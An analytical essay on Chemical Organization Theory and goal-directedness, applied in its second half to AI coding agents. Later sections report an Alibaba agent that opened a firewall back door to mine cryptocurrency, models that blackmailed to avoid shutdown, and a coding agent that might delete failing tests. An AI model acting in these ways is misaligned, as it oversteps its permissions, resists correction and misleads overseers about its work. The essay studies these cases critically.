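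Negative feedback starts only after something has gone wrong. An ordinary thermostat does nothing until the room has cooled. Buffering uses a reserve to absorb the fluctuation, as thick walls do by holding heat. The repaired ecosystem could buffer a temporary shortage of oxygen because it overproduces oxygen. Feedforward acts before the disturbance takes effect, as when a sensor outside the house starts the heating when the weather turns cold, before the room has cooled. This is more demanding, because the system needs some sign of what is coming and a suitable response to it.

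Heylighen and Busseniers (2023), in *Modeling Autopoiesis and Cognition with Reaction Networks*, treat that requirement as the beginning of cognition, which they describe as knowing which action to perform for which perturbation. Cognition improves as the system learns regularities that let it anticipate perturbations. In their 2022 paper on the origin of life, Heylighen and colleagues describe another safeguard, which is to have several pathways that make the same resource, so that losing one is not fatal. They also suggest that a cell keeps responses in reserve by using its DNA as a memory from which it produces a particular enzyme when it needs one.

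### What the theorem proves

The main mathematical result of COT is a theorem by Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio. Suppose the amounts x change according to dx/dt = Sv(x), where a reaction's rate is positive if all its inputs are present and zero otherwise. Then the resources present at any fixed point, a state in which all amounts stay constant, form an organization.

If the resources present at a fixed point produced an absent resource, its amount would rise, because no reaction can consume a resource that is absent, and the state would not be fixed. The set of resources present is therefore closed. It is also self-maintaining, because the reaction rates at the fixed point form a vector v with positive entries for which Sv = 0. This proof does not depend on the exact rate laws, so the theorem is useful where nobody has measured them. If a modeller shows that a set is not an organization,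 it cannot be the set of resources present at a steady state under any rates of this kind.

The converse is false, because the repaired ecosystem is an organization but has no fixed point with all seven resources present, since its oxygen cannot level off while its plants survive. Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio also stress that an organization may be unstable. Peter and Ibrahim illustrate this with a model of HIV infection in which healthy cells, infected cells, immune precursor cells and the killer cells that develop from them together form an organization. They started a simulation with only healthy and infected cells, then added precursors. Killer cells appeared, so all four kinds were present, but at the chosen rates the immune cells died out and the infection remained. Peter and Ibrahim list which organizations a system will actually realise as an open problem. They also report that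 the theorem extends beyond fixed points to other attractors, such as lasting oscillations. If the amounts stay clear of zero, the whole attractor lies within a single organization.

Heylighen and Beigi make the stronger claim that a system "sooner or later settles into a configuration that is closed and self-maintaining", and conclude that survival and growth are its implicit goal. Heylighen and Busseniers likewise call organizations attractors that "tend to self-organize". Their reasoning is that a set gains new products until it is closed, then loses whatever it cannot replace until the rest maintains itself. This is plausible as reasoning about sets, and Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio give a precise version for some networks. They show that if every resource either breaks down on its own or is never used up, any starting set leads to a unique largest organization. They have no such result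 for networks in general, and even where it holds, the reaction rates may not sustain that organization.

The claim can also be true but uninformative. The ecosystem as printed settles into an organization, but its plants, animals and bacteria die, leaving gases, minerals and waste that no longer react with one another. Nothing new appears in this set and nothing vanishes from it, so it passes both tests. If "settling into an organization" includes this outcome, it cannot show that a living system has survival as its goal. We would need to know whether the organization that includes the living things persists, and that requires knowing the reaction rates and the disturbances.

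Busseniers and colleagues conjecture that a closed, self-maintaining set whose members all influence one another will generally remain self-maintaining after changes in amounts or rates, provided that more input never slows a reaction. A plant and its only pollinator are a counterexample. Suppose each reproduces only when the other is present, with births of each equal to 0.1 times the product of their numbers, and half of each population dies per unit of time. With five of each, births and deaths are both 2.5, so the pair is an organization. With four of each, births are 1.6 and deaths are 2, so both species decline to extinction. CLEA's *A RESEARCH STORY* more cautiously lists among the project's assumptions the idea that goal-directed behaviour emerges in networks that have evolved into resilient organizations.

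### The reviews of the 2024 paper

Some of these weaknesses came up when Heylighen and colleagues submitted their 2024 review of COT to the journal *Systems*, which published the referees' reports. One anonymous referee called for a "strong reject", arguing that the remarks about reaction networks contained nothing new and that the paper had no simulations showing that the proposed interpretation led to new results. The authors replied that the referee had misunderstood a general introduction, and that they and others had published extensive simulations elsewhere.

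The reply deals with the missing simulations but only partly with the complaint about novelty. COT has produced results, including the HIV and *E. coli* analyses, but its users got these from the mathematics alone, without needing to think of catalysts as agents or of organizations as having goals. Another referee, who recommended publication, was also "not totally convinced" that the approach allows anything that other models do not.

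The remaining referee praised the paper and made the most useful criticism, which was that without quantities it is sometimes impossible to tell which organizations are really stable or self-sustaining. The published ecosystem example supports this criticism, because it looks like perfect recycling but counting the plants shows that it isn't. The authors agreed that a full model needs a rule for the dynamics, and said they had meant the qualitative version as a first step. They also changed a claim that COT can describe processes in "any discipline" to "the most diverse disciplines".

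### Autopoiesis without a boundary

Maturana and Varela also required an autopoietic system to produce its own boundary, as a cell produces its membrane. COT drops this condition, and *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes* (2021) describes organizations as an abstract form of autopoietic system, without reference to location in space. COT can therefore cover systems that have no membrane, such as ecosystems and networks of political decisions, to which researchers have also applied it. The same test could in principle apply to a firm or a piece of software.

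One limitation is that the basic theory does not distinguish individuals. Two bacteria of the same species in a dish contain the same kinds of molecule, so the theory represents them as one set of resources and cannot show that one died and the other lived. Flames also pass the test, so only resilience remains to distinguish them from organisms. Some combinations persist only because their members are kept apart in space. For such cases, Peter and Ibrahim describe an extension called distributed organizations, in which a set can maintain itself by dividing its reactions among different places. This extension accounts for space but makes the test more complicated.

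An organization also differs from an autopoietic system in that it need not produce all of its members. In the threshold example, no reaction makes c, but c belongs to the organization {a, c} because no reaction uses it up. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) defend the more demanding idea that a living system continuously produces the conditions of its own existence, including the causes that keep its processes going. They complain that people often confuse this with feedback loops or biochemical cycles, and they doubt that any algorithm could describe it completely. A modeller can partly capture their idea by requiring that each member be produced by at least one reaction in the set. The repaired ecosystem would still pass this test, but {a, c} would not.

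## Applying the model to AI systems

### What Heylighen has written about artificial systems

Busseniers and colleagues distinguish goals that designers impose on a system from goals intrinsic to it. Thermostats and heat-seeking missiles have imposed goals. Engineers built the missile to keep measuring the gap between its position and the heat source and to steer to close it. Organisms have intrinsic goals, above all survival and reproduction, because natural selection eliminated the systems that failed at them.

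This distinction depends on where a goal came from, since the feedback may work in much the same way in a missile and a falcon. It is also hard to reconcile with a maxim that Busseniers and colleagues take from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, that the purpose of a system is what it does. By that maxim, a faulty missile that always circles its target has circling as its goal, whatever its engineers intended.

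Heylighen and Beigi include software among the agents that carry out a company's work, along with robots, measuring instruments and rulebooks. For example, nobody in an office knows the logarithm of every number that comes up, but anyone can enter a number into a calculator, so the office as a whole knows how to find them.

Heylighen has made few statements about current AI. In March 2026, Heylighen's newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, published "Why LLMs are Not Sentient" (LLMs are large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots). "Can Chatbots suffer?" followed two days later, subtitled "More on (lack of) goal-directedness in AI". The subtitle suggests a stricter standard than that of the 2018 chapter, which attributed a rudimentary desire even to a falling stone.

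Heylighen's earlier paper *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers's discussion of the Singularity, a scenario in which AI improves itself until it surpasses human intelligence. Heylighen objects that intelligence depends on rich sensory and motor contact with the world. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge only in a network of people, computers and other technologies. Language models have since matched or surpassed people at many intellectual tasks with very little such contact, which weakens his premise. His conclusion is harder to assess, because a language model learns from the writing of millions of people and runs on machines that other people maintain, so one could describe it as part of such a network.

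### A coding agent as a list of reactions

A coding agent is a good test of Heylighen's definitions, though the example that follows is not his. It consists of a language model and a harness, a program that runs the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it as text. Suppose a user asks the agent, A, to fix a bug that makes some of a project's automatic tests fail. Six rules give a rough description of what it does:

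A : N → F, F → D, D → P, P → G, P → F, F → S

N is a new task, F is code that fails its tests, D is a diagnosis, P is a patch that A has not yet tried, and G is code that passes. A failed patch leads back to F. S is a session that the harness has stopped after five failures.

G and S are both attractors. If the agent can try up to five patches and each has a 40% chance of working, it reaches G in about 92% of sessions (1 − 0.6⁵). None of the other states is strictly in G's basin, since each can also lead to S.

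The three types of disturbance that Busseniers and colleagues distinguish have different effects:

| Type | Disturbance | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| State | A colleague undoes one of the agent's edits during the session | The tests fail again, and the agent can repair the code if it has attempts left |
| Process | The operator substitutes a weaker language model, whose patches work 10% of the time | The agent reaches G in about 41% of sessions |
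| Structural | A software library that the code needs disappears | The agent may find another library or write its own, but neither action is in the six rules |

The last row shows how coarse the six rules are. They summarise the agent's behaviour and leave out the mechanism that produces it. Nobody can write out the full list of rules for a language model, because its responses depend on billions of learned numbers.

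G looks like a goal in the 2018 sense, at least while the session lasts. It is less clear whether G meets Heylighen's later definition, which requires a far-from-equilibrium attractor. If nobody touches the code after the session, it will stay correct even with the power off, just as a marble stays at the bottom of a bowl. But in a project that many people keep changing, new faults keep appearing, and the tests continue to pass only if someone or something keeps making repairs. An agent that starts up after every change makes those repairs. By analogy with the energy requirement, the same software would have a goal in the second case but not in the first.

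### What keeps the agent running

The six rules take A for granted. To see what maintains it, we can write a second set of reactions, in which "software" means the harness and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training:

1. software + chips + power → software + chips + work
2. chips → scrap
3. people + work → people + 2 money
4. people + money → people + power
5. people + money → people + chips

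The units are arbitrary. If each reaction runs once, power, work, money and chips all return to their starting amounts, and only scrap accumulates. The set of seven resources is therefore closed and self-maintaining, so it forms an organization. Without people and money, only the first two reactions can run, and power and chips both decline.

The result depends on the boundary. Heylighen and Beigi admit that their theory leaves "quite some leeway" in deciding which components are essential, and ask only that the choice give the organization a stable identity. Here are four possible choices for the coding agent, each of which also includes whatever work and scrap the reactions produce:

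| Essential components | What outsiders supply | Self-maintaining? |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Chips and power | Yes, because no reaction uses up software |
| Software and chips | Power | No, because the chips wear out |
| Software and chips | Power and replacement chips | Yes |
| Software, chips, power, people and money | Nothing | Yes |

A modeller who wants a particular verdict can evidently get it. On the first choice, even a file that nobody ever opens would pass.

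The objection is weaker if we fix one rule in advance for all systems. For example, we could allow a system to take in energy and raw materials but require it to make every part that its behaviour needs and that wears out. A bacterium passes because it takes in sugar but makes its own enzymes and membrane. The coding agent fails because it takes in finished chips. A robotic factory that made its own chips and all its other parts could pass, so the rule does not exclude all machines. But COT does not supply this rule, so the rule needs a separate argument.

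A stricter test would require the set to produce every one of its members. Even the seven-resource network would fail, because none of its reactions produces software or people. To meet this requirement, the modeller would have to add reactions for training language models and for feeding and raising people, and the network would soon include most of the economy.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly argues that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, because it indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. It also criticizes the assumption that researchers can list the candidate goals in advance. The coding example makes that assumption by treating "the tests pass" as the goal from the start. The paper recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations, much as the VUB project did with reaction networks.

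### Who sets the goal

The user set the task, so its goal is imposed, in the terms of Busseniers and colleagues. According to Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), people mostly specify the end goals of current AI agents, and the systems work out plans and sub-goals. For example, the passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination but could not specify every turn and every split-second decision to avoid an accident.

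*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) goes further and argues that agentic AI can represent, evaluate and revise its own goals. The two accounts are compatible if the agent revises only its sub-goals. A coding agent might give up on patching a faulty component and replace it without asking anyone, while still serving the user's purpose. Replacing that purpose would be a much larger change.

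The coding agent can thus reach its task goal reliably while people supply its chips, power and weights. The repaired model ecosystem, by contrast, maintains itself, but nobody gave it a task. A bacterium both maintains itself and seeks food. Success at a task is therefore poor evidence that a system maintains itself, and a system that depends on others may still have a goal.

### Whether the agent is the model or the larger system

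Heylighen and Beigi use an office to explain how an ability can belong to a group. A client telephones John with a request, U. John recognises it as a case of V but knows nothing more about V, so he passes it to Ann. She knows that V involves W, and that Barbara is the expert on W. Barbara sees that W entails X, and Tom knows that the way to deal with X is Y:

- John: U → V
- Ann: V → W
- Barbara: W → X
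- Tom: X → Y

A fifth colleague, Jane, then carries out Y. The office can get from U to Y although none of these people knows the whole route. A challenge passes along the chain, and each person who receives it gains by acting on it, which creates a new situation that calls for someone else to act. If a broken telephone keeps Ann from reaching Barbara, the client gets no answer, even though everyone with the necessary knowledge is in the building. Heylighen and Beigi conclude that the connections between people are part of the office's knowledge.

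A coding agent could replace Barbara without any change to the notation. But the chain is not yet a super-agent. In COT, a super-agent must be closed and self-maintaining, and these rules use up U without producing it. The office becomes a super-agent only if the model also includes whatever brings in new clients, pays the staff and replaces those who leave. The example is better evidence for distributed cognition, in which knowledge and reasoning are spread across several people and tools, than for a group that acts to preserve itself.

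The catalyst definition counts too many parts of the coding agent as agents of the repair, because the weights, the harness and the program that runs the tests are all necessary for it and still there afterwards. One way to locate the goal is to replace the parts one at a time. The system will still work towards passing tests if the operator substitutes another capable language model, but it will work towards something else if the user changes the written task. The task goal therefore depends mainly on the instructions, although it takes the whole system to pursue it. A tendency that appears under many different instructions and disappears when the operator changes the weights would belong to the language model.

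Larger systems may also acquire goals. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, predicts that AI systems will connect users, cloud platforms and internet-connected devices into planetary networks that evolve goals and behave like agents. This resembles Heylighen's idea of a global brain. In Heylighen's 2026 essay, a group becomes an agent when its members' interactions are coherent and reinforce one another. Heylighen is writing about human and biological groups, and suggests shaping the conditions in which members interact more than controlling individual members. For coding agents, that might mean changing who can approve a patch or which systems an agent can reach. This would not remove a harmful tendency from the model's weights, but it could limit the tendency's effects.

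### Rival criteria for AI agency

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set a much higher standard than the catalyst definition. They require three things of an autonomous agent:

- **Individuality:** it produces or sustains itself and so distinguishes itself from its environment.
- **Normativity:** its own needs determine what counts as success or failure for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** it is the source of its actions and regulates its exchanges with the environment.

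A bacterium meets all three conditions. It makes its own parts, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, and it swims toward the sugar and away from the poison. Barandiaran and Almendros concluded that ChatGPT failed the first two conditions and partly failed the third. People maintained it, an external error measure had shaped it, and it acted only when prompted. They compared it with the protagonist of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to rely on written notes to guide his actions.

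Barandiaran and Almendros reported in 2024 that language models scored far behind people on tests of agentic work and that errors accumulated when no human corrected them. Some of this is now out of date. Chai and Railton's updated account describes agents that form, simulate and evaluate plans. A coding agent also gets its test results automatically, so nobody has to point out its failures. Barandiaran and Almendros anticipated part of this change, granting that memory, tools and planning could make a language model partly less reactive. Those additions do little to give the agent individuality or normativity, because it still does not make the chips it runs on, and a failed test does not endanger it as starvation endangers a bacterium.

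On those two points their analysis agrees with COT and with the idea of imposed goals. But Heylighen calls any catalyst an "agent", whereas they reserve the word for systems that sustain themselves. Much of the disagreement about whether a coding agent is "really" an agent is therefore about how to define the word, since both sides can accept that it carries out tasks and does not rebuild itself.

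*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes experimental interventions to distinguish systems that merely seem to have goals from systems with a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal. A thermostat stores this information in its dial, and turning the dial changes where the temperature settles. An experimenter could edit a coding agent's written task halfway through a session and see whether its behaviour changes to match, or delete the task and see whether the agent recovers it from its notes.

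Heylighen places goal-directedness on a continuum from simple dynamical systems to organisms and AI. His approach relies on disturbances, and the usual test for an attractor is to disturb the system's state and see whether it returns. Interfering with the stored goal is more informative, because it can show which part of the system the behaviour depends on.

*Goals Without Authors*, from the non-profit research group LawZero, distinguishes explicit agency, which engineers add by putting a language model in a loop that keeps it working until the task is done, from implicit agency, which emerges without anyone designing it. It traces implicit agency to two stages of training. In pre-training, a language model learns to imitate human writing, much of which expresses goals. Later training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, pushes the model to act as a coherent agent.

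LawZero's main example from real use is an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. According to a preprint that Alibaba researchers published in December 2025, the agent in effect opened a back door through the company's firewall by connecting to an outside address, and diverted computing capacity to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's security staff were the first to notice the activity. LawZero also cites experiments in which language models used blackmail when threatened with shutdown, though it concedes that the experiments had contrived elements and that one model stopped when its instructions put ethical principles first.

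Implicit agency fits Heylighen's model in one respect, since an attractor needs no designer. But its goals are hard to classify as either imposed or intrinsic, because nobody chose them for the system and they do not come from a network that maintains itself. Resistance to shutdown is the clearest example. In Heylighen's account, an organism seeks to survive because it is a self-maintaining organization. LawZero suggests that language models pick up the same behaviour from the writing of people, who generally do not want to die. A system could then act to preserve itself without being able to maintain its own hardware.

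Although the Alibaba incident is strong evidence of unwanted behaviour, it is weaker evidence that the agent had a lasting goal. Testing for an attractor would require more than one episode. The case for a goal would be much stronger if the agent found another route to the same end after staff blocked the connection, and did so under different tasks.

### What an attractor leaves out

A list of rules shows what an agent does in each state, but not which alternatives it considered. Heylighen and Beigi do allow for internal steps. Someone who sees a snake may infer that it is poisonous, that poison is deadly and that it is best to flee, while an observer sees only "snake → flee". They also describe deliberation as exploring several possible actions. But the notation has no step for comparing those actions. Chai and Railton, by contrast, treat assigning expected values to options and choosing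 between them as separate capacities. A supervisor of the coding agent would want to know whether it had considered deleting the failing tests, even if it repaired the code instead.

Deleting the tests also shows why the content of a goal matters. The user wanted working software and used the tests as a sign of it. If only tests that already passed remain, the project is in G, just as it would be after a genuine repair. A modeller who suspects this can split G into two states, but the attractor test does not show that the split is needed.

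*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a kind of experiment that could help. Its central claim is that goals combine with knowledge of the world to guide behaviour flexibly. Psychologists test for this in rats by removing the value of an outcome. For example, once a rat has learned to find water at one place in a maze, the experimenter moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place, that is evidence of a goal, but if it keeps going, it may be following a habit. For the coding agent, the user could explain halfway through that the tests are wrong and describe what the software should do. An agent that was working for the user should then stop trying to satisfy the tests, while one that carried on would seem to have passing the tests as its goal.

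*The syntax and semantics of goals* also describes goals that share a part, such as reaching a yellow cheese and a blue one, and reaching the same yellow cheese and a pink one. In reaction notation, these are "yellow + blue" and "yellow + pink". The notation shows the overlap but does not explain how a system that has learned to pursue one combination could use that knowledge to pursue the other.

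An attractor must also be a state that the system reaches. If the coding agent isn't able to fix the bug, every session ends in S, the state in which the harness stops the agent. The attractor test would then identify stopping as the goal, even though every patch was an attempt to make the tests pass. A test based only on where an AI system ends up would likewise miss a harmful aim until the system became capable of achieving it.
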